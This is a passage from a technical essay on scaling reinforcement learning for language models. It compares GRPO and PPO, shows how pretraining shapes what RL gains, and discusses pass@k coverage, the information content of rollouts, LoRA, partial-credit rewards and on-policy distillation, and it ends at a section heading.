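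Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing problems more carefully. In Khatri and colleagues' early experiments, dropping problems that the model had nearly mastered gave a higher ceiling than continuing to sample every problem equally. The program in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* favours problems with success rates near 50%, where almost every group is useful. But these methods also use up the pool, because the remaining problems are increasingly ones the model rarely solves. Unless developers add new problems of suitable difficulty, the number of rollouts needed for each useful update rises steeply. With groups of 16, each useful group takes 16 rollouts at a 50% success rate, about 108 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

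Repeating a small set of problems also leads to overfitting, where the model gets better at its training problems but not at new ones. Cheng and colleagues compared training sets of 6,000 and 500 problems. With 6,000 problems, validation scores kept improving with groups of up to 512. With 500, the best group size stopped rising at 256, and groups of 512 eventually made validation scores worse. At 32 problems per step, a run goes through the smaller set about every 16 steps and the larger one about every 188.

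The mix of problems also matters. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts, the model lost much of its ability on easier ones. Making half of the training set easy problems largely prevented this, though the model did slightly worse on the hard ones. Adding problems that the model already solved 60% to 90% of the time did not help and sometimes lowered scores.

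These experiments vary the number and difficulty of mathematics problems, so they don't measure the return from adding new kinds of training environment, such as different software tools or workplaces. New environments could give a model more to learn, but their value depends on whether the skills transfer. They also need reliable checks of success, which are easier to write for mathematics than for most work.

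### Longer tasks and learned critics

Longer attempts can help on problems where extra rollouts cannot. If a solution needs 20,000 tokens and the limit is 14,000, the success rate is zero however many times the model tries. But long attempts use more compute, and because GRPO assigns the same credit or blame to every step in an attempt, they also make it harder for the model to learn which steps led to success.

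Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, handles this with a critic, the predictive model that GRPO removed. If the critic's estimate of success rises from 20% to 70% when an agent finds the cause of a bug, training can give most of the credit to that step. But the critic's mistakes also affect training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs at Scale AI, 96 with language models and the rest on simulated control tasks.

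They describe how closely an update points in the best direction for improvement with the approximation

alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of rollouts per update, ν measures the noise, and c is the alignment that the method would reach with unlimited rollouts. A critic lowers ν, but its errors can also lower c. The next table uses invented values for GRPO (c = 1, ν = 4,000) and for PPO with an imperfect critic (c = 0.8, ν = 500).

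| Rollouts per update | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| PPO with critic | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The critic helps with small batches, but GRPO does better starting at about 5,700 rollouts, because a larger batch averages out noise but doesn't correct the critic's errors.

The language-model runs showed a similar pattern. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. In the second test, agents worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. The larger batches contained more tasks, and GRPO never used more than 16 rollouts per task. The study shows when larger batches make a critic unnecessary, but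 it does not test hundreds of rollouts per task.

For the terminal agents, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute, because it had no critic to train. A critic is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot run many rollouts per update. PPO's critic also had information that the agent lacked, including the tests used for grading. Each terminal result comes from a single training run.

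More compute per update did not always help. In the mathematics runs, GRPO scored highest on average with a batch of 1,024, and using four times as many rollouts for the same number of updates did not improve the score.

On longer tasks, a critic remains worthwhile at larger batch sizes. When Wei and colleagues lengthened each attempt from 5 actions to 200 in two simulated control tasks, GRPO's noise rose 28-fold in one and 41-fold in the other. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) also found that methods without a learned critic fell behind PPO on long control tasks.

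If noise rises in proportion to task length for language models too, a task ten times as long would need about ten times as many rollouts for an equally reliable update. Each rollout would also use about ten times as much compute, so the update would use about 100 times as much. The evidence from language models is too limited to confirm this. To catch up with the better PPO versions, GRPO needed a batch two to eight times larger on terminal tasks than on mathematics, but the two tests also used different models and kinds of task. A good critic, or rewards for completing parts of a task, could reduce the extra compute needed. Without such improvements, the same increase in RL compute would produce far fewer useful updates as developers move from short problems to long projects.

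## Whether the pretrained model limits what more RL can buy

Nearly every controlled experiment so far has treated the pretrained model as fixed. Khatri and colleagues ran the same RL recipe on two models, and the larger one had a fitted ceiling ten points higher, but the models also differed in design and pretraining data. To find out whether pretraining sets the ceiling, researchers need to vary pretraining deliberately and apply the same RL to each resulting model.

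Another approach is to compare which problems a model can solve within hundreds or thousands of attempts, before and after RL. If the pretrained model eventually solves every problem that the RL-trained model solves, RL has made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. More RL would then only bring the model closer to a limit set by pretraining.

### The whole pipeline in chess

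Varying pretraining and RL together is too expensive with large language models, so in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* Shen, Li and colleagues did it with chess. They used an ordinary language-model design, but the models read and write only chess moves, at four tokens per move. Training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token of human games from the website Lichess. The full sweep covered ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and between 200 million and 52 billion tokens.
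2. The model then imitated worked solutions to puzzles. A 200-million-parameter chess model had proposed several ways each game might continue, and a chess engine had picked the best of them as the answer.
3. In RL, the model practised on about 62,000 puzzles with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per puzzle. It earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

The RL runs used four of the ten model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each with several amounts of pretraining. The researchers trained the resulting 36 models for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The second stage was the same for every model, so differences between models of the same size come from pretraining.

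### Better pretraining raised the whole curve

Most of the runs ended before they flattened, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each and then looked for a relation between the lines and pretraining. Their combined law is

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

- C is RL compute, in arithmetic operations.
- L is the pretraining loss on human games the model had not seen.
- f(L) is the pass@1 score after 10²⁰ operations of RL. It depends only on the loss.
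- g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters N and the number of pretraining tokens T.

After 10²⁰ operations of RL, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by score (the rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.99). The next table gives values from the fitted curves for the harder puzzles.

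| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ operations of RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

With the same RL compute, the best of these models gains about three times as many points as the worst. Pretraining therefore increases the gain from RL, since the gain would be the same in every row if the two effects just added up.

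The gain from more RL compute also rises with pretraining. The fits imply that models like those in the table gain roughly 3 to 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. Ten times more pretraining tokens raise that gain by about 1.7 points, and ten times more parameters raise it by between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

A higher ceiling could explain much of this, because a sigmoid that rises further is steeper. Results on the easiest puzzles fit this explanation, since the 200M and 680M models were already close to the ceiling there and had small slopes despite good pretraining.

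Only the runs with the 20M model lasted long enough for the researchers to estimate ceilings. Across ten versions of that model, the fitted ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. This is the most direct evidence here that pretraining sets a limit, because the ten versions had the same size and went through the same imitation stage and RL recipe. But ten small models are limited evidence, and the researchers estimate that fitting ceilings for larger models would take about ten times more RL compute per run.

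The law is also less accurate for larger models. When Shen and colleagues predicted the results for each model size from the runs of the other sizes, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680M model. Predictions for still larger models should be at least that uncertain.

### The best split of compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between pretraining and RL. For each model size, Shen and colleagues looked for the split that gave the highest pass@1 at each total budget. For the 20M model, RL's share in the best split rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

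By the earlier formula, the best share for RL is r/(p + r), where r is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute and p is the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A best share of 5% therefore implies that pretraining was returning about 19 times as much as RL per tenfold increase, and a share of 32% implies only about twice as much. At small budgets the model is too weak to succeed often, so RL has little to reinforce. As the budget grows, further pretraining lowers the loss less and less, because there is a limit to how well a 20M model can predict human games.

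If model size can grow with the budget too, the best RL share changes less. The fitted law gives a best share of about 20% when the best model has 50M parameters and 28% when it has 680M. These shares are close to the quarter that follows from Ord's exchange rate, which he estimated from entirely different data, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Small deviations from the best share barely lower the predicted score.

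These shares count arithmetic operations. RL uses processors less efficiently than pretraining, so its share of GPU-hours is larger. At the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI assumes for chip utilization in each stage, RL with 28% of the operations would take about 44% of the GPU-hours. A company that splits its GPU-hours almost equally between pretraining and RL, as xAI reportedly did for Grok 4, could therefore be near the best split in the chess experiment.

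The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on whether the goal is to raise pass@1 or pass@16. RL steadily improved pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Only the 20M model made a large gain in pass@16, mostly early in training. For the other sizes, more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. Meta and Cursor have both published curves in which the equivalent measure rises during RL, so it does not always stay flat. Neither company compared that rise with what extra pretraining would have achieved.

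### What happened to individual moves

In chess, researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50M model before and during RL, and compared how highly the correct move ranked.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three. In one example, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to one wrong move and almost none to the right move, which became the model's first choice during RL. But RL also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat, as some puzzles became solvable while the model grew more confident in wrong moves on others.

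RL changed the model's probabilities more selectively than the simplest explanation implies. Under that explanation, RL sharpens the existing distribution, making likely moves more likely by the same rule everywhere. The researchers tested this by raising all the earlier probabilities to a common power, and the best power accounted for only 17% of the overall change.

Raising a move's probability through RL does not make the move new to the model. If the pretrained model gives a move a probability of 4%, the move already appears at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time. The case for a new ability is stronger when a solution needs several such moves in a row. If a puzzle needs three moves and each has a probability of 4%, the pretrained model solves it about once in 16,000 attempts. If RL raises each probability to 50%, the model solves it once in eight attempts. The pretrained model could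 already make each move, but it was unlikely to produce the full solution in a realistic number of attempts.

The chess models improved more at choosing moves than at looking ahead. During RL they considered more alternatives at each position, but the depth of their search stayed about the same. Even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50M model's rollouts contained a correct line of four moves. The experiment doesn't show whether this is due to the model's small size or the recipe.

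### How far chess can stand in for language

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They trained each version to imitate about 860,000 worked mathematics solutions, then ran RL on 24,900 problems. Longer pretraining again predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope again rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

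This supports the general pattern, but 70% of the pretraining text was mathematical, so more pretraining also meant more training on the subject that RL and the tests covered. The same amount of general text might have helped less. The check also used only one model size and measured only pass@1, so it does not test the best split across sizes or coverage over many attempts.

The exact numbers from chess should not carry over to language models. The chess vocabulary has 81 tokens, each puzzle has one designated solution, a program can check every move perfectly, and the model needs no knowledge of the world. Pretraining data is also more valuable in chess, where the fitted exponents imply that ten times more tokens remove about 79% of the data-dependent part of the loss, compared with about 48% for language. These differences change the return on pretraining and therefore the best RL share.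 Shen and colleagues present their figures as a description of how pretraining and RL interact, and they warn against using them as forecasts for language models.

### Larger models of the same family

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each model failed. They did not vary the pretraining data, so size is their only measure of how good the starting model was.

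They found that the failure rate falls as a power of RL compute, in proportion to C^(−k), where k depends on the number of parameters N:

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

K is the upper limit of k, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half of K. For the untuned base models, one set of fits gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The second column of the next table shows what these values imply for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The last column comes from a different equation, described below.

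| Parameters | Cut in failures per tenfold increase | Final score | Largest gain in the S-shaped fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6% | 18% | 7 points |
| 7B | 10% | 34% | 19 points |
| 14B | 15% | 45% | 25 points |
| 32B | 20% | 54% | 33 points |
| 72B | 23% | 61% | 31 points |

Larger models get more from RL, as in chess, but with diminishing returns to size. Going from 7B to 32B doubles the cut from a tenfold increase in RL compute, but going from 32B to 72B adds only three percentage points, and the cut would reach 27% for an infinitely large model. At small budgets, the 32B model outperformed the 72B model because it could take more training steps with the same compute.

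The saturation is less certain than the overall trend. Only one model in the family is larger than 32B, and Tan and colleagues say they could not test the trend beyond 72B. Their fits also give different limits. When they used all the base models up to 32B to predict the largest one, K was 0.152, or a maximum cut of 30%.

If the failure rate follows a power law, the only ceiling is a perfect score. In an appendix, however, Tan and colleagues fit the same data with an S-shaped curve, in which the failure rate stops falling at a level that depends on model size. This curve gives the largest gains in the table and also fits well. But they estimated those gains from the first 30% of training, and the earlier examples showed that ceilings estimated from early data are unreliable. The Qwen experiments are therefore good evidence that the pretrained model affects the rate of improvement, but weak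 evidence about how far improvement can go.

Tan and colleagues also ran the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models. The same equation fitted, and they conclude that the training process itself governs the returns to RL, whatever the model. But among tuned models, K is much lower for Llama (0.074 to 0.091) than for Qwen (0.128 to 0.148). The largest Llama model scored about 50% on the held-out problems, and the Qwen model of similar size scored about 59%. Since the two families had similar sizes and the same RL recipe, these differences suggest that something in their earlier training matters besides the number of parameters.

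Tan and colleagues held the total number of training examples constant and repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not noticeably hurt the held-out score, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. Khatri and colleagues' longest run made about 18 passes through its problems, so repetition may have contributed less to its plateau than the limits of an 8B model did. The two studies' runs differ too much in length and recipe to settle this.

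### Game agents with no pretraining

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Despite its broad title, the study involved no language models or pretraining, so its results cannot show whether pretraining limits RL.

The game experiments show how RL can scale when the model grows too. The best model size rose about 2.7-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Zheng and colleagues rated the agents by comparing their results on the same game levels, and the ratings rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. An agent trained with ten times the compute of another did better on roughly 80% of levels. Final runs with 10¹⁹ operations, 10,000 times the smallest budget in that experiment, ended only slightly below the predicted rating in both games. The language-model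 runs that flattened all kept model size fixed, which may partly explain why they flattened.

Progress was uneven even here. At one stage in Craftax, agents learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies, and a smaller model temporarily overtook a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers every RL environment.

### Counting solutions over a thousand attempts

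The argument that pretraining limits RL became prominent through Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared how many problems models could solve before and after RL, given different numbers of attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original models matched or overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns that the original model already prefers. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to solve problems that the original model can't should put more compute into pretraining.

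*ProRL* (2025), which introduced the long training recipe that BroRL later extended, reached the opposite conclusion. After prolonged RL, the trained model solved problems that the original did not solve within the same number of attempts. If this is right, short runs had made RL look more limited than it is.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found that on most mathematics benchmarks, RL raised pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, but lowered pass@1024, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task from a collection of automatically checked reasoning puzzles, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

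The original model rarely succeeded on BoxNet, and Cheng and colleagues find that coverage generally grows most where it started low, which they consider consistent with *ProRL*. The outcome also depended on the training problems and the model. Pass@1024 on the programming benchmark CodeContests moved in one direction after RL on mathematics alone and in the other after RL that also included programming problems. On AIME 2025, the same mathematics training moved pass@1024 in opposite directions for Qwen and Google's Gemma. On BoxNet, Gemma's pass@1024 rose although its pass@1 fell.

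The losses on mathematics may be smaller than they look. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models usually give less varied answers as RL proceeds, which lowers their chance of being right by accident. Wen and colleagues (2026) found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model has the better coverage.

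Solving a problem in only one of 1,024 attempts is of limited use, because someone has to generate all the attempts and pick out the correct one. That is practical only where a program can check the answers. Raising a success rate from one in a thousand to one in two makes a model useful for ordinary work even if its pass@1024 falls.

### How reweighting produces both results

Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with the theory behind their curve fits, in which a model picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL makes strategies that worked in training more likely, including on similar problems outside training. The effect on coverage depends on which problems need the strategies that become rarer.

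The same shift in strategy can widen coverage on some problems and narrow it on others. Suppose a model has two strategies, P and Q, and RL multiplies the odds of choosing P over Q by 1,000 on every problem. Suppose also that choosing the right strategy always gives a correct answer.

- On the first benchmark, the model starts by choosing P 60% of the time. P solves 90% of the problems, and only Q solves the rest.
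- On the second, P solves every problem, but the model starts by choosing it only once in 10,000 attempts.

| | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before RL | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 58% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Second benchmark | 0.01% | 9% | 10% | 100% |

On the first benchmark, the model almost stops using Q, so it often fails the problems that need Q even in 1,024 attempts. On the second, a strategy that was too rare to show up becomes common enough to find. RL added no new strategy in either case. Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems whose success rate is around one in a thousand. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage can rise or fall depending on whether RL pushes enough of those problems above or below that rate.

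For the same reason, a change in pass@k does not prove that RL created an ability or permanently removed one. A higher pass@1024, for example, may mean that RL amplified an ability that was previously too rare to appear in 1,024 samples.

Cheng and colleagues compared the models' strategies by collecting 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and having a language model group them by method. RL reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is usually much faster.

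Sixteen answers are too few to show that a method is new. If the original model used binary search 2% of the time on that question, there is a 72% chance that none of 16 answers would use it. The original model could also already use binary search, since it did so on another question in the same benchmark. RL apparently trained it to apply the method where it had rarely done so before.

The theory assumes a fixed library, so it shows that reweighting is enough to explain the results, but not that reweighting is all that happens. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) report sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. A combination of familiar steps, such as the three unlikely moves in the puzzle, is hard to classify because it counts as reweighting if each move is a strategy, but as discovery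 if only the whole solution is.

### Approaching the limit or moving it

The chess ceilings suggest that more RL approaches a limit set largely by pretraining. Once a 20M chess model has plateaued, a developer can gain far more from a better-pretrained version of it than from continuing the run. The Qwen results are weaker evidence for the same view. But the limit is not completely fixed for a given pretrained model. Khatri and colleagues raised it by 3.5 points with larger batches or longer outputs, and BroRL got further gains from a model that had stalled.

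The experiments with many attempts concern a different limit, the set of problems that the original model can ever solve. Even if RL can only reweight the original's outputs, the trained model may still be far below that limit. On BoxNet, the RL-trained model succeeded in 9.9% of single attempts, while the original could solve 34% of the problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. Further RL could more than triple the trained model's pass@1 without making it solve any problem that the original couldn't. On a benchmark where the trained model's pass@1 is already close to the original's pass@1024, reweighting alone can raise pass@1 only a little.

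Falling pass@1024 could also make later RL less productive, because a strategy that has nearly disappeared produces almost no successes to reinforce. By the same reasoning, the widening on BoxNet gives further RL more successes to reinforce, whether or not the strategies are new.

Developers can raise the limit by both improving the pretrained model and feeding the results of RL back into it. Microsoft did this when it used successful rollouts from earlier runs to restart RL on better pretrained models. Each new run could start with solutions that its pretrained model might almost never have found on its own. A ceiling measured on one pretrained model therefore applies to one run, and a series of runs can exceed it if enough of what the model learns in each run carries over to the next.

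## How much a model can learn from each attempt

Better pretraining makes RL more productive, but RL may still be inefficient because each attempt gives the model so little to learn from. Pretraining text contains a right answer for every token, while an RL rollout of 10,000 tokens or more can end in a single pass or fail. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that an hour of RL offers a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining. The calculation is straightforward, but it is harder to infer how this difference in information affects capability.

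### Counting the bits

The information in a result depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 50% this is 1 bit, the maximum. At 1% or 99% it is only about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected one.

In pretraining, the information in a token depends on how hard it is to predict. If the average is 2 bits, 10,000 tokens of text carry 20,000 bits, while a 10,000-token rollout carries 1 bit at a 50% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%. The next table gives the ratio of information from pretraining to information from RL for the same number of tokens.

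| Rollout length | 50% success | 10% success | 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,300 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 43,000 | 250,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 200,000 | 430,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2 million | 4.3 million | 25 million |

RL does slightly worse than this per unit of compute, because the model has to generate each rollout before training on it. If training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating it, RL uses four units per token and pretraining uses three, which raises every ratio by a third.

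Ord uses similar inputs. He starts from 16 bits per pretraining token, roughly enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 for most of pretraining. For RL, he assumes more than 10,000 tokens per rollout for models like o1, and about a million for agents on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. This gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. His lower figure of 1,000 applies only to rollouts of a few hundred tokens. The figure of a million tokens is a guess. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, but it is unclear how many the model typically wrote.

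### How the success rate changes the figure

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *bits per sample* that rollout length is only half of the problem. He writes the information per unit of compute as a product:

bits per operation = samples per operation × bits per sample

Longer rollouts reduce the number of samples per operation, while the success rate determines the bits of information per sample. To isolate the second effect, Patel considers a one-token answer. Pretraining shows the model the right answer, which provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model had given to that answer. RL reveals only whether the model's own guess was right, so it provides at most H(p) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

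| Probability of the right answer | Seeing the answer | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The right answer always carries at least as much information as a pass or fail, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess is correct. These formulas show an advantage for RL above 50% because they compare two different kinds of average.

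Patel concludes that RL matches pretraining only in a small region near the end of training. He reasons that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes the same amount of compute, so a model would spend most of its training at very low rates. But under the power laws he appeals to, each tenfold improvement multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. If that factor were ten, the last improvement would use about 90% of the total compute, and most of the training would happen at success rates where the model learns well from RL.

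Developers also avoid very low success rates by starting from a pretrained model and choosing problems that it sometimes solves. Patel himself suggests that pretraining and longer thinking raise the success rate during RL, which increases the information in each rollout. This may help explain why RL produced larger gains in the better-pretrained chess models. Patel also points to self-play, where a program competes against an opponent about as good as itself and so wins about half the time.

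In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the success rate matters in practice by training small models on the problems with predicted success rates nearest 50%. With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. The gains came early in training, and doubling the initial learning rate without selecting problems came within half a point of them. One possible reason for the small effect is that, by the formula, a problem with a 25% success rate still gives 0.81 bits, so there is little to gain from getting closer to 50%.

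### How small an update RL needs

If RL supplies so few bits, a very small change to the model should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from an AI company, tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and A and B are thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. At rank 1, these matrices add about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, less than 0.04% of the total.

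On two sets of mathematics problems, RL with rank-1 LoRA performed as well as RL that updated every weight. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which could supply at most 320,000 bits of information, well within the capacity of a rank-1 adapter. In supervised training, where every token supplies information, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA for RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got results competitive with leading RL-trained models.

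Thinking Machines Lab argues that the limit does not depend on rollout length. Each update is a direction multiplied by the rollout's advantage. The model and the tokens it wrote determine the direction, so only the advantage depends on the reward. If the advantage can take m different values, the update carries at most log₂ m bits about what the developer wants.

A single success reinforces thousands of tokens at once, so one result can change the model's behaviour a great deal. This is one reply to the inefficiency argument, but the model could already write those tokens, and the only new information is that the whole sequence worked.

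The limit may apply only to this type of algorithm. An agent that also learned to predict how its environment responds could learn much more from each attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

LoRA also reduces the total compute RL needs by about a quarter. Training with it takes a little over two thirds as much arithmetic as updating every weight, while generation takes the same amount with either method. This saving would shift the RL curve slightly without making it steeper.

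### What a bit is worth

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that counting bits is a poor way to predict capability. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 5.3 million rollouts in its training, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than one megabyte. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens at 2 bits each would supply nearly 4 million times as many, so if every bit were equally useful, the effect of RL would have been too small to notice. Yet the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

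One explanation is that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any given task. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Success or failure at a task, by contrast, is nearly always relevant to it. Patel adds that even a text with full instructions usually leaves out the thinking that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

Models also don't keep much of the information in their pretraining data. Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model could store 3 bits per token. But Thinking Machines Lab cites an earlier study in which networks trained on synthetic data stored only 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept 0.2 bits per token, a fifteenth of Ord's figure. The figures for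 RL are also upper limits, so the true ratio between pretraining and RL could be larger or smaller than his.

The bits a model gets from RL can also be valuable because they select among things it can already do. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely strategies for a type of problem and only one works. Identifying that strategy takes about 10 bits, and always using it would raise the success rate from 0.1% to 100%. But at a 0.1% success rate each rollout gives about 0.011 bits, so 10 bits take roughly 900 rollouts, or 9 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per rollout. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* similarly describes RL as using most of its compute to search for strategies and little to learn them.

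This explains large gains on the tasks a developer trains on, but it doesn't explain gains on other tasks. Ord's best guess is that RL's low information content limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and he expects RL to do less of this.

A small experiment in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fits this view. GRPO training on chemistry questions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's chemistry score from 41% to 69%, but its average score on three other sciences and tool use rose by less than 2 points. Training on biology, materials science or physics had similarly little effect on the other subjects. Frontier developers train on far more varied tasks, so their models may generalise better, but they have to build and run those tasks.

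### Scoring parts of an attempt

One way to help a model learn more from each attempt is to give it more than one result. Singh and colleagues stopped each rollout at five points and had the model finish it four times from each, which added 20 pass-or-fail results per rollout. If completions that started after a step succeeded far more often than those that started before it, the step probably helped, and training gave it more credit.

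The method got more out of each rollout than ordinary GRPO, but the compute would have been better used on new rollouts. After the same number of updates, the method was 1.5 points ahead. However, completions took up 91% of all generated tokens, so with an equal token budget the method made only 50 updates to GRPO's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. Completions take less time per token than updates, but with equal training time the method was still 7.8 points behind. Using one completion at each point instead of four reduced that gap to 2.2 points.

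A separate model can score the steps with fewer resources. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one to give up to eight scores per attempt at mathematics and programming tasks. Doubling the number of scores while halving the number of attempts gave almost the same final loss. Denser scoring therefore shifted the curve, but the experiment cannot show whether it also raises the ceiling on performance, because the fitted equation uses the same floor for the loss regardless of the number of scores.

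Partial credit can matter most when an agent nearly always fails. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward lowered a multi-turn agent's average score from 0.522 to 0.484, while a reward with finer gradations raised it to 0.563 and one with only three levels raised it to 0.560. The benefit came from getting some signal out of groups in which every attempt would otherwise have counted as an equal failure, rather than from a much more detailed reward, since three levels can carry at most 1.6 bits. Concentrating the credit on particular turns gave 0.510, which is worse than no training. Individual runs varied widely, from 0.44 to 0.55 with the pass-or-fail reward, so the exact differences are uncertain.

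In *EPIG-Tree*, Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026) started new continuations partway through an attempt, at the points where they expected an extra one to improve the training update most for the compute it used. Their method won 85% of games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, while GRPO levelled off early at 79%. This looks more like a higher ceiling than a faster route to the same one, but the result comes from a single small game, and a better GRPO recipe might also have delayed the plateau.

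### A teacher for every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a rollout, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall, partly because it also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches.

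It also cites the Qwen team's comparison of RL with distillation from a larger model. RL reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

These savings apply to transferring capabilities already learned through RL to smaller models or to the next pretrained model. Discovering new capabilities takes no less compute, because someone has to train the teacher first. Microsoft used successful rollouts for this kind of transfer when it restarted its long RL run.

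The experiment also tests how well the information in feedback translates into capability. Feedback on every token can carry thousands of times more information than a pass or fail, but it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100 at most, so much of the extra information was evidently redundant. Ko, Abdali and colleagues likewise find in *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* that most tokens receive almost no credit or blame, while a few with large penalties can dominate the update.

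### Learning from error messages

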